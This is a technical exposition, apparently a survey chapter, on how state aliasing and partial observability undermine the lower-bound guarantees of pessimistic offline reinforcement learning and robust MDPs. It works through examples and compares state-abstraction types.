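# State aliasing and partial observability in pessimistic and robust reinforcement learning

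## Markov states, pessimism and ambiguity sets

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, where each action brings some reward and also affects later situations. In medical treatment, online education or robotics, trying untested actions can be expensive or dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed log of past decisions. But the log has little or no data on many of the actions a new policy might take, so estimates of their value can be far too high.

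Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning picks the policy with the highest lower bound on its value. In robust Markov decision processes, an idea that goes back to the 1970s in operations research, each policy is evaluated under the least favourable model in a set of possible models. Both methods use a worst-case calculation to produce a number that should be a lower bound on the policy's true performance. Both rely on the assumption that the recorded state holds everything from the past that helps predict the future. The assumption is false under state aliasing, where situations that call for different predictions or actions share one recorded state. The subject here is how aliasing affects the lower bound.

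### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and a transition kernel $P$. The kernel is a table: $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lists among the model's assumptions that the current state and action suffice to specify the distribution of the next state. This is the Markov property. As a statement of conditional independence it reads

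$$(s_{t+1}, r_t) \;\perp\; (s_0,a_0,\dots,s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) \;\mid\; (s_t,a_t),$$

so that, given the current state and action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. The property depends on how someone describes a process as well as on the process itself. A patient's course might be Markov in a full chart and far from Markov in a record that holds only today's blood pressure.

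The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected discounted sum of rewards that follows, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$. The two satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

Replacing $V^\pi(s')$ by $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ gives the equation for the best policy. Value iteration solves it by applying the right-hand side repeatedly, and each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. In an MDP, at least one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every state, so remembering earlier states and actions cannot improve the expected return (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

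This section uses a small example adapted from one of Grand-Clément's. From a start state, each of two actions leads to either a good state G or a bad state B, and both states lead straight back to the start. Leaving G gives a reward of 1, and every other transition gives 0. If action $a$ reaches G with probability $q_a$, a policy that always takes $a$ has value $\gamma q_a/(1-\gamma^2)$ at the start, which is about $4.74\,q_a$ for $\gamma = 0.9$.

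### Hidden states and beliefs

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) the state $z$ is hidden and the agent receives only an observation $o$, drawn with a probability $O(o \mid z,a)$ that depends on the hidden state and the last action. The agent can then summarise its history of actions and observations by a belief state, the probability $b(z)$ of each hidden state given that history. After action $a$ and observation $o$ the new belief follows from Bayes' rule:

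$$b'(z') \;\propto\; O(o \mid z',a) \sum_{z} P(z' \mid z,a)\, b(z).$$

The belief state is Markov, so a POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs. But computing the belief requires the hidden-state transition kernel and the observation probabilities, which a log of observations does not directly contain.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) describes a POMDP that matters for offline learning. The agent sees the state $s$ but not which of several candidate models is the true one, and the true model stays fixed through the episode. The hidden state is the pair of $s$ and the model, and the belief is a posterior distribution over models. Suppose that in the small example $q_1$ is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal odds. Before any trial, action 1 reaches G with probability 0.5. After one trial that reached G, the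 probability that $q_1 = 0.9$ rises to 0.9, and the predicted probability of reaching G again rises to 0.82. The agent's history therefore helps it predict, even though it is back in the same start state.

### The log and its coverage

The behaviour policy $\pi_D$ is whatever produced the log, whether clinicians, an older controller or a mixture. Its data are informative about a new policy $\pi$ only so far as the two visit the same places. Write $d^\pi(s,a)$ for the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends on the pair $(s,a)$, and $d^D(s,a)$ for that pair's share of the log. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

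$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

It is infinite if $\pi$ ever visits a pair that the behaviour policy never tried.

The concentrability coefficient already relies on the Markov property. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows this by comparing the coefficient with importance sampling, an older method that reweights whole logged trajectories by how much more likely they are under the new policy than under the policy that collected the data. The paper's example has one state, two actions and a behaviour policy that picks at random. To evaluate a policy that always takes the first action, importance sampling doubles the weight at every matching step, so over 20 steps the largest weight is $2^{20}$, about a million. The concentrability coefficient is 2. Every sequence of actions passes through the same state, so data from one sequence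 can inform the value of another. Importance sampling does not use states, which is a serious disadvantage here, but for the same reason it applies directly to partially observed problems, as Jiang and Xie note.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Online algorithms often add a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions so that the agent explores them. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) propose pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts the bonus instead. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) analysed a closely related method for small state spaces, VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. With finitely many states and actions, the calculation has three steps.

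The first is counting, which sets the estimate $\widehat P(s' \mid s,a)$ to the fraction of the $N(s,a)$ occurrences of $(s,a)$ in the log that led to $s'$.

The second step is to set a penalty $b(s,a)$ at least as large as the plausible error in the estimated future value. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of $N$ independent draws between 0 and 1 lies within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ of its mean. Multiplying this bound by the range of possible future values gives a penalty that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses a sharper, Bernstein-style penalty that accounts for how much the future value varies across next states.

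The third step solves the problem backwards. For a task of $H$ steps without discounting, set $\widehat V_{H+1} = 0$ and compute, from the last step to the first,

$$\widehat Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \widehat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\widehat V_{h+1}(s') - b(s,a), \qquad \widehat V_h(s) = \max_a \widehat Q_h(s,a).$$

The policy $\hat\pi$ takes the maximising action at each step. In a discounted problem the same update runs until it settles.

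Suppose the log of the small example holds 100 trials of action 1, of which 60 reached G, and 4 trials of action 2, of which 3 did. The observed frequencies give action 2 a higher value (3.55) than action 1 (2.84). At $\delta = 0.05$ the Hoeffding margin is 0.14 for action 1 and 0.68 for action 2. The lower bounds on the probability of reaching G are therefore 0.46 and 0.07, which give penalised values of 2.20 and 0.34, so pessimism picks action 1.

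The proof that $\widehat V$ is a lower bound is short, and it shows where the Markov property comes in. Suppose the penalties are large enough, meaning that $b(s,a)$ is at least the gap between $\sum_{s'} \widehat P\,\widehat V_{h+1}$ and $\sum_{s'} P\,\widehat V_{h+1}$ for every pair and step. After the last step both the estimated and the true value are zero. If $\widehat V_{h+1}$ is no higher than the true value $V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1}$, then

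$$\widehat Q_h \;\le\; r + P\,\widehat V_{h+1} \;\le\; r + P\,V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1} \;=\; Q^{\hat\pi}_h ,$$

and the bound carries back one more step. The first inequality concerns the kernel that generated the log. The final equality is the Bellman equation for the policy in use, and it concerns the kernel that will generate the next states after deployment. The chain holds only if these are one and the same $P$. On that footing Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the value estimate in VI-LCB stays below the value of the corresponding policy at every iteration.

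A second result limits how much performance pessimism can lose. Standard analyses, summarised in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bound the shortfall from the optimal policy by twice the penalty that the optimal policy would accumulate along its own path. The log therefore needs to cover only one good policy. If it covers none, the bound still holds but may be of little use. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two uncertain payoffs, whose log contains only the arm that pays off half the time. If the penalty is large enough, the agent stays on that arm however good the other one is.

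### Robust MDPs and rectangularity

A robust MDP replaces the single kernel by an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ of kernels and looks for the policy with the best worst case, $\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal P} V_P^\pi$. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, credit the modern form to two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, which extended value iteration to this problem under a condition called rectangularity. A set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if the worst case may be chosen separately for each state and action, so that $\mathcal P$ is a product of sets $\mathcal P_{s,a}$. The minimum then moves inside the recursion, which becomes the robust Bellman equation:

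$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal P_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s') \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Under the weaker $s$-rectangularity, the transition probabilities are chosen separately for each state, but the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Ou and Bi explain the difference as a game against an opponent, conventionally called "nature", who picks the transition probabilities after seeing the action under $(s,a)$-rectangularity but must commit to them beforehand under $s$-rectangularity.

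In Grand-Clément's original version of the small example, $q_1 = p$ and $q_2 = 1-p$, with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7. An $s$-rectangular set can preserve this link between the two actions. A policy that flips a fair coin then reaches G half the time for every $p$, which guarantees a value of 2.37. The smallest $(s,a)$-rectangular set containing the same kernels also allows $q_1 = q_2 = 0.3$, and the guaranteed value drops to 1.42.

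Without any rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Ou and Bi give a new proof of this result, which goes back to Bagnell and colleagues in 2001. Enlarging the ambiguity set until it is rectangular makes the calculation tractable. The worst case over a larger set cannot be higher, so the bound stays valid but may become looser.

### Penalties as ambiguity sets

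Subtracting a penalty and minimising over a set often give the same result. In the small example, if each $q_a$ can take any value within the Hoeffding margin of its estimate, the robust Bellman equation gives exactly the penalised values, 2.20 and 0.34. With more next states, the penalty can be more cautious than the minimum. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Moving a distribution by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ can lower the expected future value by at most $\varepsilon$ times the range of future values. Subtracting $\gamma\varepsilon$ times that range is therefore at least as cautious as minimising over the total variation ball of radius $\varepsilon$.

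Ni and colleagues work out the correspondence for three families of practical algorithms, and the ambiguity sets differ considerably in what they allow.

- Some methods, among them BCQ and implicit Q-learning, estimate values without a kernel and allow the update to use only actions found in the log. If the update converges, it solves a robust MDP in which every logged pair follows the empirical frequencies exactly, while every unlogged pair leads to an absorbing state with the lowest possible reward for ever. For a lower bound the treatment of unlogged pairs is safe, since nothing real is worse. The treatment of logged pairs is not, because a pair that occurs once in the log gets no margin for error at all.
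- Others minimise explicitly over the models whose divergence from the empirical model, averaged over the log, stays below a threshold. This set does have a margin. It is not rectangular, however, since all pairs share one budget, and the robust Bellman equation does not solve it exactly.
- A third family subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty score, typically the disagreement within an ensemble of learned models. Ni and colleagues relate this to a "soft" robust MDP, in which the worst-case model may stray any distance at a price $\alpha$ per unit of divergence. When the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler kind, the minimisation comes out close to the ordinary expected future value minus its variance over $2\alpha$, which has the shape of a penalty.

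The third correspondence is the loosest. The derivation drops higher-order terms, and its variance measures randomness in the true dynamics, whereas ensemble disagreement is supposed to measure ignorance about them. The soft value around an estimated model is also pessimistic but not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true value. Because it penalizes divergence instead of strictly limiting it, it can exceed the true value by up to $\alpha$ times the average divergence between the estimated and true models.

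### The guarantee in two premises

For methods that do compute a worst case over a set, the whole guarantee follows from two premises.

1. One fixed kernel $P^\star$ over the recorded states generates both the data and the deployment. Whatever happened earlier, and whichever policy is acting, the next recorded state after $(s,a)$ has distribution $P^\star(\cdot \mid s,a)$.
2. The ambiguity set contains $P^\star$.

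Since a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any one member, it follows that

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal P} V_P^\pi \;\le\; V_{P^\star}^\pi \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

and the worst-case value is a lower bound on what the policy will earn. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, build the set from data, as the models close to the maximum-likelihood estimate, and show that the policy with the best worst case falls short of any comparison policy by an amount that shrinks like $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of logged transitions and $C$ a concentrability coefficient for the comparison policy. The comparison policy may even use the whole history. That generality concerns policies only; the transitions in their log still come from a kernel that depends on nothing but the recorded state and action.

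If the candidate models include the true one, an analyst can make the second premise hold with any desired probability by widening the set, and more data allow a narrower set at the same confidence level. The first premise is a claim about what the record contains, so it depends on neither the confidence level nor the amount of data. With unlimited data on every pair, the set in Uehara and Sun's construction shrinks toward a single kernel, but the first premise is no more secure. If that premise is false, there is no $P^\star$ for the set to contain, and the inequality above does not apply. Robust POMDPs, which place the ambiguity set on the hidden-state model, are one attempt to do without the first premise. From here on, the concern is how that premise fails and what can replace it.

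## How merged situations defeat a pessimistic lower bound

A recorded state aliases two hidden states when both can produce that record and some action has a different expected reward, or different probabilities for the next record, in each. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) gives the example of a robot that can only see forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, but the view ahead is the same either way. Such a robot will sometimes act wrongly, and a pessimistic method may not give a valid lower bound on its performance, because the bound assumes a transition kernel over recorded states and under aliasing there may be no such kernel.

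### Perceptual aliasing

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, studied what they called perceptual aliasing in a program that learned to stack coloured blocks. The program registered the details of only two marked objects at a time, so different piles could give it identical input. To isolate the effect, they used a corridor where the agent starts at $s_0$ and passes through $s_1$ to $s_6$ to reach a goal with a reward of 5,000. With a discount factor of 0.8, the true value of $s_2$ is 2,048, and that of $s_5$, three steps nearer the goal, is 4,000. They then gave the agent the same internal state for $s_2$ and $s_5$.

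Moving right is best in both places, so the merger does not harm an agent that already knows what to do, but it does harm one that is still learning. One-step Q-learning moves the value of a state and action toward the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the agent keeps moving right, it visits $s_2$ and $s_5$ equally often, and the merged state's value $v$ settles at about 2,690, the solution of $v = \tfrac12(0.8^3 v) + \tfrac12(4{,}000)$. The state $s_4$, one step before $s_5$, gets $0.8v$, about 2,150. From $s_3$, stepping back into the merged state now looks better than stepping forward to $s_4$, so the agent turns back. Whitehead and Ballard call this spurious peak in value an aberrational maximum.

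An agent that turns back at $s_3$ rarely reaches $s_5$, so the running average falls toward the value for $s_2$ and the peak disappears. The agent then goes right and reaches $s_5$ again, and the peak returns. Learning oscillates among policies without settling on one because the value of the merged state depends on the agent's current policy.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), asked how much return an agent can lose when two states are merged. Their example has two hidden states, one observation and two actions. The action that earns $R$ in one state earns $-R$ in the other, and the state switches whenever the agent earns $R$. An agent that sees the state earns $R$ at every step. An agent that sees only the observation and always takes the same action earns at best $R$ on the first step and $-R$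 on every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is at best $-8R$, compared with $10R$ for the agent that sees the state. Singh and colleagues conclude that the loss can be arbitrarily high because $R$ can be arbitrarily large. When rewards have a fixed scale, the loss relative to the range of possible returns matters more, and here the agent's return is close to the worst possible, $-10R$.

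A figure in the same paper, credited there to Richard Sutton, shows two observations that both lead to a third with no immediate payoff. One of the two reliably earns a payoff of 2 a step later and the other does not. A learner that updates each value from the next observation alone gives both the same value, because both lead to the same observation in its data.

McCallum's *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* defines the hidden state problem in the way that best suits pessimistic methods. Under this definition, an agent has a hidden state problem if its state representation is "non-Markovian with respect to actions and utility". Because the problem lies in the representation, a better sensor or a longer memory might remove it without any change in the world.

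### Why the kernel depends on the policy

The averaging in these examples has a simple general form when the policy chooses actions from the current record alone, taking $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid o)$. Write $\mu_t^\pi(z,o)$ for the probability that at step $t$ the hidden state is $z$ and the record shows $o$. One step of the process gives

$$\mu_{t+1}^\pi(z',o') = \sum_{z,o,a} \mu_t^\pi(z,o)\,\pi(a \mid o)\,P(z' \mid z,a)\,O(o' \mid z',a).$$

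Among the occasions on which the record shows $o$, hidden state $z$ therefore has the share

$$w_t^\pi(z \mid o) = \frac{\mu_t^\pi(z,o)}{\sum_{\tilde z}\mu_t^\pi(\tilde z,o)}.$$

The probability that the next record is $o'$, given $o$ and $a$, is an average over hidden states with these shares as weights:

$$\Pr\nolimits_t^\pi(o' \mid o,a) = \sum_z w_t^\pi(z \mid o)\,K(o' \mid z,a), \qquad K(o' \mid z,a) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z,a)\,O(o' \mid z',a).$$

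The expected reward after $(o,a)$ is an average of $r(z,a)$ with the same weights.

The factor $K$ belongs to the environment and stays the same. The weights carry the whole earlier course of the policy, since $\pi$ enters the recursion at every step. A new policy that reaches the hidden states behind $o$ in different proportions changes the probability of $o'$ after $(o,a)$, although nothing in the environment has changed. Unless the average comes out the same for every set of weights that some policy can produce, no single table $P(o' \mid o,a)$ describes the records under all policies. In that case no member of an ambiguity set is the true one. (If whoever chose the logged actions saw more than $o$, the weights depend on the action as well. That is confounding, which has a section of its own.)

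*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) derives the same kind of average for a function that maps detailed states to coarser ones. The paper notes that a common treatment of state abstraction gives each detailed state a fixed weight within its group, which makes the coarse process Markov by assumption. In its four-state example, the detailed dynamics are deterministic. Under a random policy, one action in the merged state leads back to an earlier state with probability 0.5, but this probability is 1 given that the agent has just come from that earlier state. The weights can also change over time under a fixed policy, for instance when the process starts far from its long-run distribution.

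In the four-state example, adding a fixed number of past observations to the record does not repair it, because the agent can repeat an action in the merged state any number of times, and what happens when it leaves depends on how it entered. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) give a general argument in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*. The hidden state links each observation to later ones by a path that does not pass through the observations in between. Barring exact cancellations, some dependence on the more distant past therefore remains however many observations the record holds. The section on histories covers how quickly this dependence fades.

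The transition frequencies in data from a behaviour policy $\pi_D$ also estimate an average over the merged hidden states, weighted by how often $\pi_D$ reaches each one. Singh and colleagues similarly prove that Q-learning under a fixed exploratory policy converges to the solution of a Bellman equation that weights each hidden state by how often that policy reaches it. A different exploratory policy leads to a different limit, which cannot happen in an MDP.

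### The two-route example

A pessimistic bound can fail in a problem with only two steps and one unknown number. At the start state $x$, action $a$ gives no reward and leads to the hidden state G, while action $b$ gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to the hidden state B. Both hidden states are recorded as $o$. At $o$, the agent can "stop" for a certain reward of 0.5, or "go" for a reward of 1 from G and 0 from B. Rewards are not discounted.

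If a policy takes $a$ with probability $p$, the record $o$ stands for G with probability $p$, so "go" succeeds with probability $p$. The kernel depends on the policy only through $p$. Suppose the behaviour policy took $a$ 90% of the time and chose between "go" and "stop" at random. A log of 2,000 episodes would then contain about 1,000 trials of "go", about 900 of them successful, giving an estimated success probability of 0.9.

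Pessimistic value iteration proceeds as before. The 95% Hoeffding margin for 1,000 samples is 0.043, so the lower bound on the chance of success is 0.857. Nothing else is uncertain, since both first actions always lead to $o$ and the payments of 0.2 and 0.5 are fixed. The algorithm therefore chooses "go" (0.857) over "stop" (0.5) at $o$, and $b$ (0.2 + 0.857) over $a$ (0.857) at $x$. A robust MDP whose ambiguity set contains every chance of success from 0.857 to 0.943 leads to the same choices.

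| Policy | True value | Lower bound, 1,000 samples of "go" | Lower bound, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then go | 1.0 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| $a$, then stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $b$, then go | 0.2 | 1.057 | 1.096 |
| $b$, then stop | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The chosen policy, $b$ and then "go", has a lower bound of 1.057 but earns 0.2. It is the worst of the four policies and does worse than the behaviour policy, which averages 0.72. The bound also exceeds 1.0, the most that any policy could earn if it saw the hidden state. A hundred times more data makes the bound slightly less accurate, because the margin shrinks to 0.004 and the bound rises to 1.096. As the data grows without limit, the margin vanishes and the bound approaches 1.1.

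The proof of the lower bound assumes that the log and the deployed policy share the same transition kernel. In this example, "go" succeeds with probability 0.9 in the log but 0 under the deployed policy. The penalty correctly covers the gap between the estimate and 0.9, but no term covers the gap between 0.9 and 0.

The fitted model also predicts an average return of 0.72 for the behaviour policy, which is exactly right, so comparing predicted with logged returns would reveal no problem. The errors for the two routes cancel at the 90/10 split and appear only when optimisation moves away from it. Sorting the trials of "go" by the first action would expose the errors, since all 900 or so that followed $a$ succeeded and all 100 or so that followed $b$ failed. The section on testing covers such checks.

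### Excluded kernels, undefined kernels and poor coverage

When a deployed policy does worse than its bound, people usually suspect that the ambiguity set was too small. In the earlier example, the set for action 1 contains every probability of reaching the good state from 0.46 to 0.74. If the true probability were 0.4, the set would exclude it and the bound could be false. At the 95% level, chance alone causes this in at most one log in twenty, and a change in the environment after data collection could also cause it. Either way, a true kernel exists at some definite distance from the set, and widening the set by that distance restores the guarantee for every policy.

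In the two-route example one cannot say which success probability the set ought to contain until one has named a policy. Each policy that acts on the record alone does have a kernel of its own, $P^\pi$, which reproduces the records and rewards that it generates (in longer problems this kernel may vary with the time step). The guarantee therefore survives in a weaker form:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal P} V_P^\pi \;\le\; V^\pi \quad \text{if } P^\pi \in \mathcal P .$$

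But the condition now has to hold for whichever policy the optimiser selects, and a set built around the log is built around $P^{\pi_D}$. The confidence level is the probability that the set contains $P^{\pi_D}$, and it doesn't measure how far $P^\pi$ is from $P^{\pi_D}$.

Poor coverage is a different problem. In that case, the true kernel exists and the set contains it, but the set is wide because the log has few relevant trials, so the bound is valid but low. The two-route log, by contrast, covers every pair of record and action, and the concentrability coefficient is 10 for the chosen policy and 2 for the best one. Under the result of Uehara and Sun, the shortfall from the best policy should shrink like $\sqrt{2/n}$, but it stays at 0.8 for every $n$.

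Coverage is adequate even at the level of hidden states. One episode in twenty takes $b$ and then "go", so a log of 2,000 episodes contains about 100 of them, each with a return of 0.2. Importance sampling, which ignores states, would average those returns and estimate the policy's value correctly. The record, however, pools these episodes with nine times as many successes from the other route. Because the behaviour policy takes $b$ in 10% of episodes, $b$ looks well explored, but its low returns are too rare to pull down the estimate for "go". Worse coverage would have been safer here, because if the behaviour policy had never taken $b$, a pessimistic method would have avoided it for lack of data and found the best policy.

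### Is this just model error?

A practitioner may reply that every model has errors, that penalties and ambiguity sets exist to account for them, and that aliasing is another source of error, which a somewhat larger penalty would cover.

Apart from sampling noise, the estimated chance of success in the example exceeds the real one by $0.9 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the deployed policy takes $a$. More data reduces the noise but not this error. The estimate is 0.1 too low for a policy that always takes $a$, which is harmless to a lower bound, and 0.9 too high for one that always takes $b$. Because the error varies between policies, it can change their ranking. The optimiser searches for the policy with the highest bound, so it tends to select policies whose success is overestimated. Even if the reward for $b$ were 0.001 instead of 0.2, the calculation would still choose $b$, and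 the policy's return would be 0.001.

Penalties based on the spread of outcomes do not fix this. Before designing their own algorithm, Whitehead and Ballard tried the penalty used by SAMUEL, an existing rule-learning system that ranked each rule by its average return minus the estimated variance of that return. SAMUEL had done well at a simulated missile-evasion task, but the same idea performed poorly on the block-stacking task. Their explanation is again the weighting. The world states behind one internal state do not occur equally often, especially once the policy has begun to converge, so a badly inconsistent decision can show little variance. The same happens in the two-route log, where outcomes of "go" have a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting all of it leaves 0.6 for "go" at $o$, and $b$ followed by "go" still has the highest score, 0.8.

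Whitehead and Ballard instead adopted a much harsher algorithm, which resets the value of a decision to zero whenever that value turns out to be too high. The method relies on a deterministic world, where a lower return than expected can only mean that the agent has confused two situations. If outcomes are partly random, a low return may be due to chance. As McCallum points out, the method also needs a route to the goal that avoids aliased states, but in the two-route example every path runs through $o$.

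The practitioner is right that some fixed margin covers the error for every policy. In the example, that margin is 0.9. But no amount of logged data leads to that figure under the Markov assumption, because it depends on how much the hidden states differ. A margin that large also cancels the whole estimate. The section on widening the ambiguity set discusses whether a smaller set is enough.

### When merging does no harm

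Merging is often useful, and Whitehead and Ballard write that perceptual aliasing can be "a blessing or a curse". A robot that must pick up a green block gains from ignoring everything else on the table. The formula for the policy-dependent kernel shows that a merger is safe if all the terms being averaged are equal, because the weights then don't affect the average.

The terms are equal if, for every action, hidden states that share a record also share their expected rewards and their probabilities of leading to each next record. This is the condition for bisimulation, and *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses essentially the same condition to define a Markov state representation. When it holds, any policy that acts on the merged states has the same expected return as in the full description. The condition must hold for all the merged groups together. If a corridor with its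 own record separated $o$ from the choice between "go" and "stop", G and B would agree on the next record and differ only one step later. The merger at $o$ would meet the condition when checked alone, but the bound would fail as before.

The bound is also correct if no policy can shift the weights and the past gives no clue to the hidden state. Suppose that either action at $x$ led to G with probability 0.9, drawn afresh each time. About 900 of 1,000 trials of "go" would again succeed, and the bound of 1.057 would be correct, since $b$ followed by "go" would really be worth 1.1. The hidden state would then be ordinary randomness. Allen and colleagues recover a fixed kernel in the special case where the weights depend on neither the policy nor the time. The weights can shift even if the agent's actions never change the hidden variable. For example, no treatment changes a patient's genotype,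 but the choice of treatment affects which patients later show a given blood pressure, and so changes the mix of genotypes behind that reading.

Noisy sensors need not cause aliasing. Allen and colleagues work with block MDPs, in which one hidden state can produce many different observations but each observation comes from only one hidden state. In their 6 × 6 grid, each position produces many noisy images, and any one image still identifies the position. Aliasing can arise when the learning system compresses the images and merges two positions by mistake.

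Merging situations can also be harmless under one policy and harmful under another. Suau and colleagues built a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour. The right goal gives a reward of +1 and the wrong one −1. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has learned to take one route for green and another for purple, its location alone reveals the colour. Its representation can then drop the signal and remain Markov for every state the policy visits. When Suau and colleagues tested trained agents in a version of the maze with a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one route to the other, the return fell sharply, because agents that left their usual route could no longer pick the right goal. An offline learner faces the same risk with data from a single skilled operator. The recorded state may be Markov throughout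 the log but not under a new policy that reaches the same locations by other routes.

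## Which state abstractions preserve a pessimistic guarantee

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that assigns each detailed state $s$ to a group $c=\phi(s)$, and the agent sees only the group. Grouping by bisimulation keeps a pessimistic bound valid but allows few states to be merged. Looser abstractions give smaller problems, and some still lead an ordinary planner to the best policy. That is not enough for a pessimistic learner, which must also correctly bound the value of suboptimal policies.

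### Five kinds of abstraction

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted the state abstractions then in use into five kinds, and *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) restates their definitions. Each kind requires any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group to share some property.

1. The model (bisimulation): $r(s_1,a)=r(s_2,a)$ and $\sum_{s'\in c}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in c}P(s'\mid s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ and every group $c$.
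2. Every policy's values: $Q^\pi(s_1,a)=Q^\pi(s_2,a)$ for every policy $\pi$ and action $a$.
3. The optimal action values: $Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every $a$, where $Q^*$ assumes the best possible play afterwards.
4. The optimal action and its value: the same action is best in both states, and $V^*(s_1)=V^*(s_2)$.
5. The optimal action alone: $\pi^*(s_1)=\pi^*(s_2)$.

An abstraction that meets one of these definitions also meets all the later ones. The table describes a model fitted to an unlimited log of the groups, with data on every action.

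| Merged states share | One kernel for all policies | Correct value for every policy | Planning finds an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | yes | yes | yes |
| every policy's values | not always | yes | yes |
| optimal action values | not always | not always | yes |
| optimal action and its value | not always | not always | yes |
| optimal action alone | not always | not always | not always |

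The last column follows results that Walsh, Li and Littman summarise in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Whitehead and Ballard's corridor belongs in the bottom row because its two merged places share only the best action.

Walsh and colleagues also give an example of how much each kind of abstraction can discard. An agent on a small grid has a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter, and the colour and counter take $d$ values each. One action raises the counter at a cost of 1. Another raises the colour at a cost of 1 plus the current colour. An abstraction that preserves the optimal action values must keep X, Y and the colour. One that preserves the optimal action and its value needs only X and Y. X alone determines the optimal action, but planning on X alone gives a suboptimal policy.

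Dropping the counter preserves a pessimistic bound because the counter affects no reward and no other variable. Dropping the colour can break the bound, even though a planner can do without it. If the operator who produced the log seldom raised the colour more than once, the model estimates a penalty of about 1 per press, and a policy that presses five times in a row from colour 0 incurs a total penalty of 15 instead of the predicted 5.

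### Correct values without a fixed kernel

Two states can have the same value under every policy but different rewards and transitions. Suppose $s_1$ gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, while $s_2$ gives no reward and leads to a state $u$ where every action gives a reward of 0.5. Without discounting, both $s_1$ and $s_2$ are worth 0.5 under any policy. But if they are merged, what follows the merged state depends on how often a policy reaches it through $s_2$, so no single transition kernel describes the data from all policies.

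The lower bound survives anyway. Let $w(s\mid c)$ be any set of weights on the states in a group, summing to 1, and let $\pi$ be a policy that acts on the groups. Then

$$\sum_{s\in c} w(s\mid c)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big]=\sum_{s\in c} w(s\mid c)\,Q^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(c,a),$$

because $Q^\pi$ is the same for every state in the group. The true values therefore solve the Bellman equation of the averaged model, whatever the weights. If an ambiguity set contains the log's averaged model, its worst case is a valid lower bound for every policy, although that model may predict the next record badly. The single kernel in the first premise of the guarantee is thus sufficient but not necessary. It is enough that one model in the set gives every policy its true value.

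Rewards and transitions must come from the same log, because their errors cancel only when both are averaged with the same weights. If $s_1$ accounts for 90% of the visits, the model has an average reward of 0.45 and a 10% chance of reaching $u$, so the value is again 0.5.

### Why optimal values are not enough

The same calculation with $V^*$ in place of $V^\pi$ shows that, for an abstraction of the third kind, $V^*$ solves the averaged model's optimality equation under any weights, so a planner with unlimited data on every action finds an optimal policy and its correct value. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) similarly shows that near-optimal performance does not require the abstract process to be an MDP.

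When data are limited, pessimistic value iteration produces an estimate $\widehat V$ that is no higher than $V^*$, but the guarantee requires $\widehat V$ to be no higher than $V^{\hat\pi}$, the value of the policy it selects. These bounds differ whenever $\hat\pi$ is suboptimal, which happens often because the algorithm avoids good actions with few trials.

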